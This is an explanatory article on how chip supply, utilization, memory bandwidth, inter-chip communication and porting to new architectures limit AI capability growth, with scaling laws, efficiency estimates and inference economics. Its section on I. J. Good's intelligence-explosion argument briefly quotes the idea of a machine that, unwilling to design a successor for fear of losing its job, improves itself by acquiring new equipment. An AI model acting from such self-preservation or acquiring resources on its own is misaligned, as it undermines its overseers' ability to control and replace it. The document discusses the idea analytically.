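# How hardware limits and moving to new chips constrain the growth of AI capability

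## What does it mean for hardware to limit an AI system?

An AI system is software that runs on physical machines, so how capable it can become depends partly on how fast those machines calculate, how much data they can hold and move, how many of them a developer can get, and how well the software uses them. The large models behind today's chatbots run in data centers full of specialized chips. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), put chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies whose costs it could break down.

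### Compute and its uses

AI researchers call processing power compute and count it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second, written FLOP/s. Accelerators are chips built to do huge numbers of these operations at the same time, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips.

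A chip's rated speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the precision doubles the speed, so two FLOP/s figures are comparable only at the same precision. Accelerators also vary widely, so analysts often measure them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. This conversion covers arithmetic but leaves out memory, which also matters.

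Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model. Inference compute runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Experimental compute is used for research runs that do not themselves produce a released model, such as a small test of an idea before using it in a large run.

Experiments and other research work take most of the development budget wherever outsiders have been able to look. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had just published their spending in order to list on the stock exchange. The MiniMax figure depends on a rough guess about one family of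 models, and without that family it drops to about 12%. All three figures are shares of dollars spent. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the computation is probably larger than its share of the money.

Inference, or running models for users, takes chips that could otherwise go to research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development.

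### Measuring capability

Capability means what a system can do, judged by its results on tasks. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or jobs. Any one benchmark eventually stops being useful for comparing good models, because they all score close to 100%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Many models have been run on several of the same benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses the overlap to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. Models that do well on the harder ones score higher. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Since September 2024, when the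 first models trained to reason at length before answering came out, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Developers can inflate a model's score on the index by tuning it to the well-known benchmarks the index includes, and a model that excels in one specialty may score poorly overall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a different measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time human experts take, and most of the tasks are in software. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

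### Three separate limits

Hardware can limit an AI system because there is too little of it. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and a chip being used to serve customers could not run experiments at the same time.

Hardware can also limit an AI system when the software is poorly matched to the chips. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training reaches only 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, a fraction known as utilization.

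The price of more chips and the wait for them also limit developers. The H100 cost $34,000 when it came out, and the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

All three meet in the formula that Denain and Wu use to price a training run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s needs 18.7 million chip-hours at 15% utilization and 8 million at 35%. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $37 million and $16 million respectively. A developer with 10,000 chips would need 78 days at 15% utilization and 33 days at 35%. To finish in 33 days at 15%, it would need more than 23,000 chips. Software that is well fitted to the chips can therefore make up for a shortage of them, but only up to a point, since utilization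 cannot exceed 100%.

Better training methods can also shrink the FLOP at the top of the fraction, because they reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. They multiply it by training compute to get effective compute, so a method that is twice as efficient doubles the effective compute on the same chips.

### Any computer can run any program, at a price

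In principle, an AI system that moves to a different kind of chip can still do the same computation. The mathematician Alan Turing explained why in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

A digital computer is always in one of a finite number of states, and its next state depends only on its current state and input, so a table can describe everything it does. Turing's simple example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. With three wheel positions and two lever positions, the table has six entries. Any computer that stores this table can imitate the wheel by keeping track of the current position, looking up the next one, and reporting whether the lamp would be lit.

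The same method works when the machine to be imitated is itself a computer. A computer's table is far too large to write out (the one at Manchester in 1950 had about 2^165,000 possible states), but a short set of rules can generate each entry as it is needed. The imitating machine stores the other machine's state, about 165,000 binary digits in this case, and applies the rules. Turing therefore concluded that, speed aside, there is no need to design a new machine for each new computation.

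Turing held that one digital computer can imitate another if it has enough storage, is fast enough, and is "programmed afresh" for each machine it imitates. Changing hardware involves the same requirements. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century and never finished, would have been equivalent to the Manchester machine in this sense, but by Turing's reckoning about a hundred times slower. An hour's work on the Manchester machine would have taken the Analytical Engine about four days.

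One modern accelerator can imitate another instruction by instruction, but it may need several of its own instructions for each one it imitates, so engineers usually rewrite the software for the new chip instead. This work, called porting, involves changes throughout the software stack, the layers of code between a model's mathematics and the chip. If the new chip has too little memory, some of the data must go on other chips or in slower storage. A chip design is an unfamiliar architecture for an AI system if the system has no well-tuned software for it. The system can still run on that design, but it may be too slow to be worth using.

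### The best program depends on the machine

Turing could ignore speed because his argument was about what is possible, but a system that acts in the world has to answer in time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) presents a theory of rational behavior built around that fact.

An agent, in their account, is anything that perceives and acts, and it has two parts. The architecture, M, is the machine. The program, l, is what the machine runs, and it must come from L_M, the finite set of all programs that M can run. Put the two into a set of environments E, and the result has some average value V(l, M, E), which says how well things turn out. The bounded-optimal program is the one in L_M with the highest value:

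l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

The older ideal of perfect rationality ignores the limits of the machine. A perfectly rational chess player always makes the best possible move, but no real computer can do that within tournament time. A program that searched every line to the end would find the right move but run out of time. Russell and Subramanian instead imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. It can hold any one of a vast but finite number of programs, a small fraction of which play legal chess. At least one of those must have the best expected results on that computer under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

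The best program for an AI agent to run may depend on the computer. Suppose an agent has ten seconds to answer and can run either of two programs. The large one needs 400 trillion FLOP and gives answers worth 0.9 on average, while the small one needs 40 trillion and gives answers worth 0.6. Engineers have tuned the large program for an older machine. A newer machine has twice the rated speed, but nobody has tuned either program for it yet.

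| | Older machine, peak 100 trillion FLOP/s | Newer machine, peak 200 trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Large program (value 0.9) | 50% utilization, 8 seconds | 10% utilization, 20 seconds |
| Small program (value 0.6) | 20% utilization, 2 seconds | 20% utilization, 1 second |

Russell and Subramanian prove that, for a fixed deadline, the best choice is the procedure with the highest value among those that finish in time. On the older machine, that is the large program. The large program misses the deadline on the newer machine, so the small one becomes the best choice, and the value of the agent's answers falls from 0.9 to 0.6 even though the new chip has double the rated speed. If engineers raise the large program's utilization on the new chip from 10% to 20%, it finishes in exactly ten seconds and becomes the better choice again.

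Changing the machine can change the best program even without a hard deadline. If each second of delay reduces the value by c, their rule is to maximize value minus c times the running time. The large program is then best on the older machine when c is below 0.05, but on the newer machine only when c is below about 0.016. When c is between those figures, the best program differs between the two machines.

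The fall to 0.6 applies only to the programs now available. Bounded optimality considers every program the machine could run, including those nobody has written, so L_M for the newer machine also contains a well-tuned version of the large program. The newer machine's true optimum may therefore be well above what its owner's programs can achieve. That gap comes from a shortage of software, and adding chips is only one way to make up for it.

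Russell and Subramanian measured a small gap of this kind in a model of a mail-sorting machine, which must read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. A well-chosen sequence of neural networks, quick ones first, beat the best single network by about 7% at the best sorting speed, with no extra computing power. They also proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if some fixed speed-up or enlargement of its machine would let it match any rival on the original machine, however complex the environment becomes. More hardware can therefore make up for the shortcomings of a program that meets this standard, while a program that fails it will keep meeting problems on which a rival with less hardware does better.

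The theory is much more useful for defining the best program than for finding it. Das, another computer scientist, points out that somebody must first decide which problems the agent should expect, and that even then finding the best program is usually intractable. In practice, developers compare the programs they have.

### Good's argument

The search for better programs and machines might itself be done by a machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion," with human intelligence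 left far behind.

Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, which was far more than anybody was likely to spend. Good also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel," with a great many parts working at once as in the brain, which no computer of the time came near. Yet in Good's account, hardware hardly slows the intelligence explosion. Good thought it fairly probable that, once somebody could build a machine of ordinary human ability, an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money. Good also wrote that a machine that refused to design its successor for fear of losing its job could still improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment."

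Good's argument moves from designing a better machine to having one, but building that machine may take new hardware. If the improvement is a better program for the chips already in place, the next round can begin as soon as the program is ready. But a given machine can run only a finite number of programs, so for any set of tasks there is a best one, and improvement on that machine has to stop there. Nobody knows how far today's programs are from that point. If the better design calls for more chips, somebody has to make them, pay for them and supply the electricity. If it calls for different chips, the system's software has to move to a new architecture, where it may run badly at first. Researchers still dispute whether a shortage of compute would stall AI that does AI research, and Good's argument leaves open what happens to the intelligence explosion when each round needs more hardware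 than the last, or a different kind.

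## How does more compute turn into more capability?

How much a chip shortage holds back a developer depends on how much capability extra compute adds. Researchers estimate this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs of different sizes. The main finding is that multiplying compute by a given factor gives about the same gain each time, so each further gain of that size takes far more compute than the one before.

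### Why each gain takes a multiple of the compute

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures the remaining error, which never reaches zero because text is not fully predictable.

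To find a scaling law, researchers vary the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, while keeping the model's basic design, the kind of text and the training method fixed. Training takes about 6ND FLOP because, for each token, every parameter accounts for about two FLOP when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameters.

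Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the loss L with a formula of this form:

L = L_min + a/N^α + b/D^β

L_min is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. The exponents α and β both came out near 0.3, so doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the text does the same to the third. Doubling both takes four times the compute, and the next fourfold increase removes only about a fifth of the extra loss that is left. Halving the extra loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, or about a hundred times the compute.

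The loss falls smoothly because it is an average over a huge number of predictions. Models are usually thought to learn common patterns first, such as grammar. The remaining patterns are rarer, so learning one improves only a few predictions. But researchers got the formula by fitting measurements, and it may not hold for runs much larger than the ones they measured.

These experiments also changed how developers divide their compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that advice rested on the early stages of unfinished training runs, which favored large models with little training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with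 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and a quarter of the training text, and beat it on a wide range of tasks.

Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 120N² FLOP. The best model for a budget of 10^25 FLOP therefore has about 290 billion parameters and trains on about 5.8 trillion tokens.

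### Scaling reinforcement learning

Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Researchers track the pass rate, the share of tasks the model gets right.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate R with an S-shaped curve:

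R = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In this formula, the pass rate can come close to its ceiling within a practical budget, after which more compute adds almost nothing, whereas pretraining loss approaches its floor slowly.

The curve also shows how small experiments can mislead. Suppose two methods both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from its starting point to its ceiling with one unit of compute. The second has a ceiling of 80% but needs four units to get halfway. After one unit the first method leads by 40% to 32%, but after 16 units the second leads by 68% to 58%. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which the method that looked better with little compute was worse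 with a lot. A developer short of chips for experiments can avoid this mistake by fitting the curve to the early part of each run and extrapolating.

It is less clear how far that extrapolation can reach. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that most runs stop well before the plateau, and that in this range a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate, fits about as well. In math, both laws gave reliable predictions when extrapolated to up to twice the compute, but developers often want to scale up much further. Predictions were worse in coding and planning, where the training results are noisier. In reinforcement learning outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size also follows a power law in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,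 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most scaling laws for the reinforcement learning of language models remain unpublished.

### How much capability a doubling buys

A lower loss matters to users only if it makes the model better at tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, modeled the link as a straight line:

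capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k is the gain from compute, and b is higher for better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate k at about 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Meta's Llama 2 models are consistent with this estimate. The 70-billion-parameter version took ten times the compute of the 7-billion one, because both trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, and it scores 15.2 points higher in Epoch AI's data.

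At this slope, doubling compute adds 4.5 points and a fivefold increase adds 10.5. With everything else equal, going from 10,000 to 20,000 chips therefore adds 4.5 points, while the next 10,000 chips add only 2.6.

However, the slope varies between model families. From the smallest to the largest Llama 3.1 model, compute rises about fiftyfold but the score rises by only 13.6 points, or 3.5 points per unit of the natural log of compute. The scores of older models are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the smaller Llama 2 model runs from 89 to 105.

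### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods raise b in the formula above, but researchers usually express the gain as algorithmic efficiency. For example, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

Nobody can observe efficiency directly at the frontier, so researchers infer it from the progress that growth in compute does not explain. Ho and colleagues first measured the slope, or how much scores rise with compute, within three Llama families, each trained with a single recipe. They then removed the effect of compute from the frontier models' scores and used the remaining gains to estimate how fast efficiency was rising. Their central estimate was a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from the slope, because a lower slope means better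 methods account for more of the progress.

Other estimates cover different things. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 3 times a year, which covers only pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also include the later stages of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the models that reach a given score with the least compute, whether or not they are the best models of their time.

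| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | ECI points a year at a slope of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 7.1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5 times | 8.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | 6 times | 11.6 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 times | 15.0 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier scores | 16 to 60 times | 18 to 27 |

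At a slope of 6.5, a tenfold yearly gain would account for the whole rise in the best ECI score, about 14 points a year, which would mean that growth in compute contributed nothing. The higher estimates and the slope of 6.5 therefore cannot both be right for the frontier. MIRI's estimate is for catching up, which can go much faster than progress at the frontier.

### A year of progress, with and without more compute

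Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this makes effective compute grow fifteenfold a year. At a slope of 6.5 points per unit of the natural log of effective compute, that growth corresponds to a rise of 17.6 points a year, 3.6 more than the observed 14.

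The slope may be too high. The average slope that Ho and colleagues measured is about 4 points when converted to the ECI's scale. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, as they estimate, that slope gives 13.6 points a year, almost exactly the observed rise. But the match doesn't independently confirm their slope, because they derived the sixfold figure from the same slope and the same progress.

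Training compute may also have grown less than fivefold a year in this period. The rate is uncertain because there are few public figures for models released after 2024. Growth of 2.9 times a year would close the gap. For comparison, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Reasoning models make the gap wider. Part of their gain comes from working longer on each question, which neither training compute nor pretraining efficiency includes. The best score without reasoning rose by only 6 points a year between 2023 and early 2025, about a third of what the sum gives. The sum roughly indicates the size of each contribution, but it cannot predict a year's progress to within a few points.

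If training compute stopped growing but efficiency still tripled every year, about 7 of the 14 points gained each year would remain. Ho and colleagues, using their own method and scale, find that a similar share would remain, about 0.3 of the 0.55 units the frontier gains each year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Subtracting the 10.5 points attributed to compute from the observed 14 gives a lower estimate of 3.5. So a freeze in training compute would probably cut the current pace by at least half.

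Efficiency may not keep improving at its old rate if compute growth slows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many past gains depend on the scale of training. Finding new methods also takes experiments that use compute.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast around this dependence. They measure capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

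Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second gives the rate at which efficiency improves. More experiments raise that rate, while β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, each term on the right of the first equation then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of total research compute. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at steady exponential rates since 2018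 or 2019. In the model, this implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The model also predicts that, for a fixed training method, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly by estimating time horizons from benchmark scores. One shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, though the line flattened for the largest models. Adjusting for how far each model departed from the Chinchilla proportions raised that share to 95%. Their slope of 0.454 means that ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and still shows some flattening.

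The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On that projection, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. A 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the old trend would suggest.

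A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Going from one-day to one-month tasks, measured in working time, takes about 4.4 doublings. That would take about two and a half years at seven months per doubling, the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, and five years with compute growing half as fast. The delays are longer if the flattening in the test is real. In a projection that includes it, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

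The forecast's calendar dates may be too late, because progress had probably sped up by the time it was made. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's yearly gain on their scale nearly doubled from about April 2024. The relative effect of a slowdown depends on the second equation, which has no term for researchers, human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues knew that this simplification rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. When they added human staff, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that staff numbers would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, the rate at OpenAI. If AI systems could do researchers' work, the supply of labor might grow much faster, and the slowdown would matter less.

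In this model, freezing compute completely gives a harsher result than the 7 points a year above. Efficiency would keep rising, but each new idea would take more experiments than the last, with no additional compute to run them, so the growth rate would fall toward zero.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer that cannot train a larger model can spend more compute running the one it has. The model can write out its reasoning step by step, which lets it split up a problem and correct its own mistakes. It can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one success 65% of the time. Making more attempts is useful only if somebody can tell which one is right, and it doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

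Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) examined several such techniques before reasoning models existed. It estimated that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times the inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. At a slope of 6.5, that is worth 7.5 to 15 ECI points, or about six months to a year of progress at the frontier. But every task then takes ten times as much compute to run, while a better-trained model keeps its advantage on every task with no extra compute per token.

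Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured the exchange between training and inference compute in recent models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with about 111,000 output tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts work out to about 1.2.) If the models with less training are also smaller, each token takes less arithmetic, so inference compute grows by a smaller factor than the number of tokens.

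How much capability extra compute adds depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra inference token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. Larger models generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, so extra inference is a weaker substitute for training on the hardest tasks.

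Developers also make the opposite trade, training a small model on many more tokens than Chinchilla's proportions suggest so that it needs less compute to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The same compute could have trained a model almost ten times as large at 20 tokens per parameter. That model would probably have been better, but each token it produced would have taken almost ten times the arithmetic. For a company serving millions of people, the small model can use less compute overall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the typical model's size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has been shrinking by about 40% a year.

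Both exchanges have limits. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the useful range at a few orders of magnitude. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models can usually use more tokens before their scores level off, but at any given number of tokens, models with more training compute still score higher.

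## Why does a chip deliver less than its rated speed?

A chip's rated speed covers only its arithmetic. Before doing that arithmetic, the chip has to fetch the numbers from its memory, and when a model is spread over several chips, the chips must also pass partial results to each other. If data arrives more slowly than the chip can use it, the arithmetic units sit idle. This idle time helps explain why training often reaches only 15% to 35% of peak speed. A chip that answers one user at a time can run below 1% of peak.

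### The roofline model

Memory can limit a chip through its size or its bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read or write. The H100 has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At 8-bit precision, where each number takes one byte, the chip's peak speed is about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak.

Chip programmers combine the two rates in the roofline model:

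attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

FLOP per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves. The attainable speed rises with this ratio until it reaches the chip's peak, which on the H100 happens at about 600 FLOP per byte. Below that ratio, a faster arithmetic unit would not speed up the program.

Suppose one H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each. Each token takes two FLOP per parameter, or 140 billion FLOP, so the arithmetic alone would allow about 14,000 tokens a second. But the chip also has to read all 70 GB of weights for each token, which takes 21 milliseconds and limits it to 48 tokens a second. The program does only 2 FLOP for each byte it reads, and the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak.

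Real chips also fall short of these figures. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that an H100 can sustain about 75% of its rated bandwidth and 70% of its rated arithmetic. At 75% of rated bandwidth, 48 tokens a second would fall to about 36.

### Serving many requests at once

The usual remedy is to answer many requests together, in a batch. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for every request. With b requests, W bytes of weights, N parameters, memory bandwidth B and peak speed C, the time per step is

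max(W/B, 2Nb/C)

The H100 in the example would take the same 21 milliseconds per step with any number of requests up to about 300. Each user would still get 48 tokens a second, and the chip's total output would rise from 48 tokens a second to about 14,000. Beyond 300 requests, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more slows each user's output without raising the total.

This calculation leaves out the memory each request needs. While generating text, a model stores results for every earlier token, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 164 kilobytes per token of context if each stored number takes one byte, so a context of 8,000 tokens takes 1.3 GB. The weights leave 10 GB free on an H100, enough for seven such requests. Each request gets about 42 tokens a second, for a total of roughly 300, which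 is 2% of what the calculation allows.

A larger memory would help only up to a point. Requests can share the weights, but each has its own context, which the chip has to read in full for every new token. At 8,000 tokens of context, those reads alone limit the H100 to about 2,600 tokens a second, however many requests it serves. Once contexts are longer than roughly 1,500 tokens, this model can't use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity while generating text, whatever the batch size.

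Arithmetic is the limit when a chip reads a prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and one pass over the weights serves thousands of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modeled both reading and writing for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. While one request is writing its answer, software can use the idle arithmetic units to read another request's prompt. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, the time to finish B requests is then the longer of 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory traffic. The two are equal at 869 requests, and beyond that arithmetic is the limit. With 25,000-token prompts they are equal at only 130 requests, because the model has to compare each token with all the earlier ones, and that arithmetic grows with the square of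 the prompt's length.

Epoch AI checked the model against 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. The best fit came from assuming that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds added per token. The 30% also covers the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the model leaves out. With those corrections, all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000-token prompts.

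### Easing the memory limit

Model and chip designers have both worked on this limit. Kimi K2.6 compresses its stored context to about 35 kilobytes per token, a fifth of what Llama 3 70B needs, although it has 14 times as many parameters. Reading that context then takes about four times as much arithmetic, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

Another technique, speculative decoding, produces several tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that agree with its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing but raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up the reading of prompts. In Erdil's model, it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at roughly the same cost per token.

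Memory size can matter more than the specifications suggest. Nvidia's GB300 has 1.5 times the arithmetic speed of the GB200, about 1.5 times the memory and the same bandwidth, but the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the output on one large model. Its report *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* attributes the gain beyond 1.5 times to the larger memory, which lets one GB300 rack run an efficient arrangement of the model that does not fit on a GB200 rack.

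Operators can also move stored context to slower memory. According to SemiAnalysis, long-running agents make this necessary because their contexts outgrow the chips' fast memory. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA and Nebius in which eight Nvidia B300 chips served 512 coding sessions for eight hours. Without extra storage, 60% of the prompt processing was repeated work on context the chips had already processed and then dropped. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in the result, but the mechanism is plausible.

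OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, to let programs use more of the bandwidth its memory already has, the company told a chip conference in August 2026. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. The lead was smaller when Nvidia's chip used a technique that OpenAI had left out of the main comparison. Adding more memory is hard at the moment because the three main makers have sold all they can produce through 2027.

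### Why more chips do not make one answer much faster

A developer can also split the weights over several chips, so that each reads only its share. Two chips halve the reading time, but communication between the chips limits the gain from adding more. Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix, so after each matrix multiplication the chips have to combine their partial results before any of them can continue. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer of the model. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 exchanges in sequence for every token, and it can't start on the next token until it has generated the current one.

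In Erdil's simple version, the time per token with G chips is

2 × m × h × (√G − 1) + W/(G × B)

where m is the number of exchanges per token and h is the time a message takes to pass from one chip to the next, at best about a millionth of a second. The square root appears because engineers slice the matrices in both directions, so each exchange involves only √G chips. The second term shrinks as G grows, but the first keeps growing. For the 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, ignoring arithmetic, the formula gives these speeds for a single request:

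| Chips | Waiting for messages | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 20.9 ms | 48 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 5.2 ms | 171 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 1.3 ms | 310 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.3 ms | 208 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.1 ms | 103 |

Sixteen chips give about six and a half times the speed of one, and 256 chips are slower than four. In practice engineers would arrange a large group so that messages take fewer steps, which would make the decline gentler, but the extra chips still wouldn't help. In Erdil's fuller model, which adds a 6.8-microsecond start-up delay to each exchange, a language model of the same size reaches at most 189 tokens a second, on 24 chips, even with speculative decoding.

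Larger models are slower still. If models get deeper as they grow, as the ones Hoffmann and colleagues trained did, the shortest possible time per token rises with roughly the square root of the number of parameters. Measurements Google published in 2022 fit this closely. Its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. So a developer that uses more compute to train a bigger model gets a slower one, and adding chips can't fully recover the lost speed.

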